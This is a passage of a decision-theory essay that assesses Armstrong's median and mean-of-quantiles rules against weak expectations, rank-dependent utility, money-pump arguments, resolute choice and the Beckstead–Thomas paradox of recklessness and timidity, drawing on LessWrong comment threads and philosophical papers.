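Additivity still holds for a smaller class of gambles, those with a finite weak expectation. Kenny Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) proposes valuing a gamble by its weak expectation, the number that its average payout will almost certainly be close to over many independent plays. If the average for X is probably near v and the average for Y is probably near w, then the average for X + Y is probably near v + w. Vallentyne and Lauwers give two conditions for a finite weak expectation. The probability of a gain or loss larger than t must shrink faster than 1/t, and the mean of the gamble with its largest gains and losses removed must converge as the cutoff rises. Under these conditions Mₙ tends to the weak expectation, because the tails are too thin for the choice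 of cut to matter. The Pasadena game, which alternates between gains and losses of 2ᵏ/k, meets these conditions and has a weak expectation of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The Cauchy distribution does not qualify, and neither do X and Y. As Gray and Vogt explain, the average of any number of independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so the average payoff from repeated play never settles. They also show that another way of limiting the effect of the tails, multiplying large payoffs by a factor that fades to zero, can give the Cauchy distribution any value. Armstrong could have had additivity by giving up the Cauchy distribution, but that distribution was one of his reasons for leaving the mean. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that even the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth.

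### Relatives in statistics and economics

One commenter under *Mean of quantiles* asked why Armstrong was reinventing the wheel. Statisticians already have many averages of this kind. John Tukey's trimean gives the median twice the weight of each quartile, while M₄ weights all three equally. A trimmed mean drops a fixed percentage of outcomes at each end and averages the rest. It equals the mean when nothing is trimmed and approaches the median as the percentage trimmed at each end nears 50%.

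The trimmed mean looks like the better choice for Pascal's mugging because the agent still ignores small chances of a prize, but the prize's weight no longer jumps suddenly as its probability rises. With 25% trimmed at each end, a 24% chance of a prize still has no weight, but a 26% chance has a weight of 2% instead of a third.

Mₙ belongs to the rank-dependent family in decision theory, which John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general formula, which starts with the worst outcome, x₁. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that outcome or better. The result is the expected utility if r(p) = p, and Mₙ if r is the staircase function r(p) = (⌈np⌉ − 1)/(n − 1). For the five-outcome gamble at n = 4, Mₙ is −50 + 1 × 50 + (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) ×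 10 + 0 × 980 = 10.

Lara Buchak argues that a rank-dependent rule is rational because people may reasonably care more about how things go in the worse cases. Her risk-avoidant agents have a smooth r that curves upwards, so they discount every benefit they are not sure to get. The staircase lacks this rationale because it rounds small chances down to zero and large chances up to certainty, which makes the agent cautious about long shots but careless about a 24% risk of losing everything. Buchak's work does suggest an answer to the problem of the missing utility scale, since her representation theorem recovers both r and the utilities from an agent's preferences.

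*Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* has axioms that fit Armstrong's rule more closely. Apart from a technical condition, they require that only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, that a gamble which always pays at least as much as another is at least as good, that adding a constant to every payoff adds it to the value, and that the value of the sum of two comonotonic gambles is the sum of their values. Two gambles are comonotonic if neither goes up when the other goes down. For bounded gambles, the rules that satisfy these axioms are exactly the weighted averages of quantiles. X and Y are not comonotonic, since moving from B to C raises X and lowers Y, so their values need not add up to the value of X + Y.

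Averaging several quantiles can give value to an option that a single quantile treats as worthless. Chambers and Miller (2023) show this flaw of single quantiles in *Multiple Adjusted Quantiles*. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely. Asset A pays 4 in bad times and 6 in good times, while B pays 0 and 10. The right to choose between them after learning whether times are good or bad pays 4 and 10. This right is worth 4 by the median, no more than A alone. M₄ is about 4.7 for A, about 3.3 for B and 6 for the right to choose. Chambers and Miller prove that, given two further conditions on rescaling and continuity, single quantiles are the only measures for which a choice between comonotonic assets is never worth more than the better asset.

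### Choosing n

In a comment on *Mean of quantiles*, Lumifer asked what a compromise between the median and the mean was supposed to optimise, and how anyone could tell a good compromise from a bad one. When statisticians estimate an unknown centre from a noisy sample, they judge such a compromise by how it balances accuracy on well-behaved data against resistance to outliers. Gjm pointed out that this hardly applies to Armstrong's agent, which already knows the whole distribution and only has to rank it against others.

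Houshalter replied that the choice is partly subjective, and economists treat the quantile level in much the same way. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) notes, following Manski, that the level represents a decision maker's attitude to risk. In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare* (2025), which applies quantiles to the welfare of a population, the level represents an attitude to inequality. On this view n is a matter of taste, but an agent can't express separate tastes for gains and losses, because the same n sets the threshold for both. If an agent judges each choice in isolation and wants to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, it needs an n of at least a million. That leaves it open to any mugger whose story it gives a probability above one in a million.

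Houshalter's own compromise also has an adjustable parameter, n. It values a gamble at the median of the distribution of averages of n random draws from it. With n = 1 this is the ordinary median, and as n grows it approaches the mean, if there is one. A prize starts to count when n draws are more likely than not to include it, which for n = 100 means a probability above about 0.7%. Under Mₙ, the threshold for the same n is 1%. Houshalter came to prefer Armstrong's version, but Houshalter's has a clearer meaning because it describes what would typically happen over n plays.

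Kaj Sotala tried to derive the number of plays from the length of a life. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, he considers an offer of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Someone who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, with a 99.9999999998% chance of none of them paying off. Sotala first proposed ignoring a probability if the expected number of successes over a lifetime is below one. He admitted that this cutoff is probably too high, because it implies not wearing seat belts, and he had no principled way to choose a lower one.

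Commenters added two objections. A catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years would not matter to someone with an 80-year life, but one that happens every 79.99 years would dominate all their decisions. The cutoff also depends on how people group their risks. If an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases, a person who considers the diseases one by one ignores them all, although the chance of getting at least one is about 63% if they are independent. Armstrong's rule also has the first problem, because the value it assigns to a gamble jumps at certain probabilities. It avoids the second if the agent evaluates whole policies, but not if the agent makes each decision separately. At n = 4, two separate 24% chances of the same prize are worth nothing each, while a single 48% chance is worth a third of the prize.

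Another commenter on Sotala's post suggested choosing the cutoff that gives the best median outcome over a lifetime, which comes closest to answering Lumifer. Over L similar independent deals, at least one success becomes more likely than not once the probability per deal exceeds about 0.69/L. A person who judges deals one at a time can match this threshold by setting n to about 1.44L, or roughly 2.7 billion for Sotala's 1.9 billion deals. But the only justification for this n is the median of the whole policy, and someone who can calculate that median doesn't need to average quantiles.

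## What the rules give up: independence and large gains at small odds

Both of Armstrong's rules assign every gamble a single number, so they can compare any two gambles (completeness) and never rank gambles in a circle (transitivity). Transitivity protects them from the simplest money pump, which leads an agent round in a circle and, as *Money pumping* shows, works only on preferences that aren't transitive. The rules break the axioms of continuity and independence.

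### Continuity and independence

Continuity requires some mixture of payoffs 10 and 0 to be exactly as good as a sure payoff of 1. The median of such a mixture is 10 if the chance of 10 is above 50% and 0 otherwise, so the median rule violates continuity. The quartile average (the mean-of-quantiles rule with n = 4) also violates it, because the average can only be 0, 10/3, 20/3 or 10.

Armstrong noted in *Median utility rather than mean?* that the median satisfies weaker forms of continuity. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) states one such form, which requires only that some mixture of the best and worst options beats the middle one and that some other mixture loses to it. The median satisfies it here, since a 60% chance of 10 beats the sure 1 and a 40% chance loses to it. But the median can violate even this form when the options are risky. Suppose the worst option is a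 coin toss between 0 and 100, for which Q(1/2) = 0. Mixing in any chance of a sure 10, however small, lowers the probability of 0 below 50% and raises the median to 10, so every mixture beats the sure 1.

Independence matters more than continuity in this debate. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms one by one, Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but he claims less for continuity.

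A median maximiser prefers a 60% chance of 10 to a sure 1. If both options first face a 20% risk of paying nothing, the chance of 10 falls to 48%, so the gamble's median is 0. The other option still has an 80% chance of paying 1, so its median is 1. The preference reverses even though the same risk was added to both options. The preference of someone who maximises the quartile average also reverses if the gamble starts with a 30% chance of 10, which the added risk cuts to 24%.

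| Rule | Gamble | Gamble alone | Sure 1 alone | Gamble after 20% risk | Sure 1 after 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% chance of 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quartile average | 30% chance of 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An opponent can make money from this reversal. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the gamble, and there is a 20% risk that the ticket turns out to be void.

1. Before anyone knows whether the ticket is void, the opponent offers to replace the gamble with the sure 1 for a fee of 0.1. This raises the median from 0 to 0.9, so the agent pays.
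2. If the ticket is good, the opponent offers to change it back for another 0.1. The agent now compares a certain 0.9 with a 60% chance of 9.8, and pays again.

The agent ends up with its original gamble minus 0.2, or with a void ticket minus 0.1. It would have done better in every case by refusing both trades. The same two offers also leave an agent that uses the quartile average worse off with the 30% gamble.

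An agent that looks ahead will refuse the first trade because it knows that it would later change back. But looking ahead exposes it to a different money pump. Suppose the agent starts with the sure 1 and a free option to switch to the gamble once it knows that the ticket is good. It predicts that it will switch, which leaves it with a 48% chance of 10 and a median of 0. It will therefore pay 0.5 to have the option removed, since this raises the median to 0.5, even though it could keep the sure 1 for free by not switching.

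### Choosing one policy for every world

In 1988 Peter Hammond proved a theorem that explains why these pumps work. As Kendiukhov (2026) explains in the LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom*, an agent must satisfy independence if it is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. Dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out the plans it makes. Consequentialism here means that its choice at each step depends only on what can still happen. An agent can therefore violate independence and stay dynamically consistent by giving up consequentialism. Edward McClennen developed this approach in 1990 as resolute choice. A resolute agent evaluates all its possible plans at the start, picks the best one and carries it out without reconsidering.

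Armstrong defended the median in much the same way. The agent chooses its whole policy in a single "ultra-choice", so nobody can money-pump it. Against the opponent with the ticket, the best policy is to pay the first fee and refuse the second, which gives a median of 0.9.

The drawback is that the agent keeps its 0.9 when the ticket turns out to be good, although the median rule, applied afresh, would favour the 60% chance of 9.8. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, and it does face a dilemma here. Either the agent prefers the gamble and is acting against its own preferences, or it no longer prefers the gamble and has given up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. Armstrong's agent can answer that it only ever had preferences about whole policies.

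A commenter called V_V objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already apply to a single choice, so an agent can't escape them by choosing a policy. V_V is right about the axioms, but the objection doesn't restore the money pump. A single choice requires transitivity, since circular preferences may leave no best option, but it doesn't require independence, which relates the agent's actual choice to others it might have faced.

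AlexMennen replied that an agent can also be inconsistent between possible worlds. In the example, restated with the numbers from the table, the agent will make only one decision in its life. In world X, it chooses between the 60% gamble and the sure 1, and in world Y it makes the same choice with the added 20% risk of getting nothing. A median maximiser picks the gamble in X and the sure 1 in Y, and would give up 0.1 for its choice in either world. If X has a probability of 4/9 and Y has a probability of 5/9, the agent has a 4/9 chance of getting the gamble, a 4/9 chance of getting the 1 and a 1/9 chance of getting nothing. It could have had the same chances without giving anything up by picking the sure 1 in X and the gamble in Y.

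This is a good objection to an agent that applies the median rule after learning which world it is in, but it fails if the agent chooses its policy beforehand. The two mixed policies then differ only in their fees, and paying a fee never raises a median. The agent chooses neither, because taking the gamble in both worlds gives a 53% chance of 10 and therefore a median of 10. Under the quartile average, the agent also takes the 30% gamble in both worlds.

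Late in the discussion, AlexMennen asked whether Armstrong had meant this all along, and compared it to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy from its initial beliefs and sticks to it whatever it learns. Armstrong said he had. AlexMennen thought this version would behave more like expected utility, but was so hard to analyse that both its faults and its supposed advantages were difficult to establish.

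So an agent can violate independence without being exploitable, but it has to follow a policy that looks odd to the agent carrying it out. An agent in world Y takes a gamble that leaves it with nothing 52% of the time, because of a world X that turned out not to be real. The agent must also have chosen its policy before learning anything relevant, which no human has done.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

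An agent that nobody can exploit may still turn down offers that it should take. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, proved that every theory of how to rank gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive:

- A theory is reckless if, for any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for sure.
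- A theory is timid if a slight drop in the probability of some payoff can outweigh any finite increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".

The proof starts with a sure payoff. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A finite number of slight drops, each offset by a larger payoff, can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive number. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

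Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

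Someone who maximises expected years of life accepts every trade. A median maximiser accepts 692 of them and refuses the 693rd, which would lower the chance of success from 50.04% to 49.99%. Someone who maximises the quartile average accepts about twice as many. The weight on the prize falls from 1 to 2/3 at the 288th trade and to 1/3 at the 693rd, but each of those trades also multiplies the years by ten, which more than makes up for the lower weight. They refuse the 1,386th trade because it would reduce the weight to zero. For comparison, the table includes an expected utility maximiser whose utility for x years is x/(x + 1,000), which never reaches 1.

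| Rule | First trade refused | Years on the final ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, bounded | 7th | 10⁶ | 99.4% |
| Median | 693rd | 10⁶⁹² | 50.04% |
| Quartile average | 1,386th | 10¹³⁸⁵ | 25.02% |
| Mean of quantiles, n = 1,000 | 6,905th | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | 0.1% |
| Expected years | None | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻²¹ |

Both of Armstrong's rules are therefore timid, though hardly in the everyday sense. An agent using the quartile average will trade a guaranteed year of life for a ticket with a 25% chance of winning, but will then refuse to lower that chance by another 0.025 percentage points, however many years the prize offers.

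Beckstead and Thomas call this pattern threshold timidity, and they find it strange even when the threshold is tiny. The median rule's threshold is 50%, so it ranks a 50.01% chance of creating one happy life above a 49.99% chance of creating 10⁸⁰ of them.

They also have an argument that makes timidity harder to accept, and it adapts easily to the median. Suppose a rescue machine has a 50.05% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, but in 0.1% of all cases the new machine saves only 999 where the old one would have saved 1,000. When the machine works, the redesign usually saves 9,000 more lives, and at worst it saves one fewer. Yet the median falls from 1,000 to 999, so a median maximiser keeps the old machine.

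Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Given some weak assumptions, Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain, which brings back Pascal's Wager. Kosonen's thesis has a finite example in which Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin every fifty years. Heads means bliss on an unimaginable number of planets, and tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Over 20 million offers, the chance of heads ever coming up is one in a number too large to write out. Pascal accepts each time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. The usual long-run argument for expected utility is that it is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy, but Kosonen points out that this argument supports refusing here. The median rule also implies refusing.

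### Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

AlexMennen thought that the right response to Pascal's mugging was to accept that utility is bounded, and proposed a test. An agent is offered a trade in which it gets an outcome A instead of a better outcome B almost all the time, but with a tiny probability p gets a wonderful outcome D instead of a terrible outcome C. If there is some p for which no C and D are extreme enough to make the agent accept, its utility is bounded. On this view, people who would refuse the mugger whatever he promised already have bounded preferences.

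Armstrong replied that choosing to bound an unbounded utility function because of muggers itself violates independence. He said that people have to construct their utility functions from a mess of preferences, and that the result depends on which choices they happen to consider. This describes people fairly, but independence is a condition on the preferences an agent ends up with, and an agent that maximises a bounded utility function satisfies it. AlexMennen also had not suggested bounding a previously unbounded function.

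Bounded utility is still timid, since Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory that maximises expected value is timid exactly when it has an upper limit on value. In their example, a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, an agent should not accept one extra second of misery on tails in return for 10⁸⁰ years on heads. An agent using the median rule would also refuse, because Q(1/2) is the misery. An agent using the quartile average would accept, because one of the three quantiles falls on heads. Kosonen adds that bounded theories, when combined with the view that a population's value is the sum of the value of its lives, can recommend gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

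Another option is to ignore small probabilities. The simplest version drops every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but the answer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years could count as one likely outcome or as billions of unlikely ones, each with slightly different details. Beckstead and Thomas fix this with tail discounting, which values gambles by the trimmed mean from the previous section and uses the trimmed ends only to break ties. Quantile rules avoid the problem in the same way, by adding up probabilities from the worst outcome upward.

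Armstrong's rules also share the main weakness of probability discounting. In the thesis *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that rounding small probabilities down to zero violates independence and continuity, and that these violations expose an agent to money pumps. Kosonen singles out the Independence Money Pump as a difficult challenge and considers resolute choice as one way to avoid it. Someone who ignores small probabilities therefore needs much the same defence as Armstrong.

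### Should unrelated facts matter?

Many philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism", and some of them defend it. One of the main arguments for it is that anyone who rejects it must let distant, unrelated facts affect their choices. Beckstead and Thomas give a general version of this argument, and the median rule is a stark example of the problem.

Suppose there is a 49.95% chance that a distant galaxy contains a million happy people, and that otherwise it is empty. An agent on Earth can switch on one of two machines. The small machine creates a million people, but has only a 0.1% chance of working, and works only if the galaxy is empty. The large machine creates a trillion times as many people, and works only if the galaxy is inhabited. With the large machine, there is a 50.05% chance that the galaxy is empty and nobody is created, so the median number of people is zero. The small machine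 reduces the chance of that outcome to 49.95%, so the median is a million. A median maximiser therefore chooses the small machine, though it would be indifferent between the two if the galaxy were certainly empty.

The median maximiser's reason to wear a seat belt depended on unrelated uncertainty in the same way. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's objection to this kind of dependence. Wilkinson imagines an agent that rejects fanaticism and is uncertain about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. This uncertainty can make the agent rank a risky option above a safe one, even though it would stop doing so once it learned the facts, whatever they were. Wilkinson asks why the agent would need to do the research before changing its mind.

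The median maximiser has this problem when deciding whether to wear a seat belt. It wears the belt while it doesn't know how the rest of its life will otherwise go. If it found out exactly, a one-in-a-million risk of death would no longer change its median utility, and it would take the belt off, whatever it had learned. An agent that had committed itself to a policy would keep the belt on, but only by disregarding what it had learned.

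Russell found neither argument persuasive, because fanatics face the same problem. A fanatic can construct a version of the St Petersburg game that is better than every possible prize it offers. Let X be such a game, and let Y be an independent game with slightly better prizes, none as good as playing X. The fanatic prefers Y to X, but knows that whatever prize Y gives will be worse than playing X.

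The principle that distant lives should never affect a choice also leads to a contradiction. Russell considers a lottery W that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Two other lotteries, X and Y, create 1, 3, 7 and so on happy lives with the same probabilities, so both are worse than W. A separate coin toss decides how X and Y relate to W. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. Together, X and Y therefore always create twice as many lives as W. If distant lives made no difference, replacing two copies of W with X nearby and Y far away would have to be worse, even though the total number of lives is the same in every case.

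The principle is consistent if it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version supports fanaticism. Russell left open whether there is any reason to accept it without the general version, and thought the contradiction should make people less confident about particular cases too. These doubts weaken the case for fanaticism more than they help the median rule. The choice between the two machines involves only a few outcomes, and preferring the small one still looks like a mistake.

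Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the debate has focused too much on choices between a sure thing and a long shot. In real decisions, the good outcome usually already has a substantial probability, which the agent can change only slightly. For example, a voter's candidate may have about a 50% chance of winning. Voting raises that chance by a tiny amount, while staying at home gives the voter an hour of television whoever wins.

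Armstrong's median and mean-of-quantiles rules do badly near their thresholds, where both can give a tiny change in probability far more weight than expected utility does. Suppose a voter values a win for their candidate at 3 and an hour of television at 1, and that voting instead of watching raises the chance of a win from 49.9999% to 50.0001%. Staying at home gives 4 if the candidate wins and 1 otherwise, so the median is 1. Voting gives 3 or 0, and the median is 3. The median maximiser therefore votes, giving up a certain 1 for an expected gain of 0.000006. Someone maximising the average of the quartiles does the same only if a win is worth more than 3.

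Tarsney proves that no theory can rule out fanatical choices in this wider class of cases if it accepts that preferences never run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Bounded utility and tail discounting accept all three principles, so they are not fully anti-fanatical either. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some pairs of gambles unranked, so that rationality requires neither the fanatical preference nor its opposite. Armstrong's rules can't leave any pair unranked, because they assign a number to every gamble.
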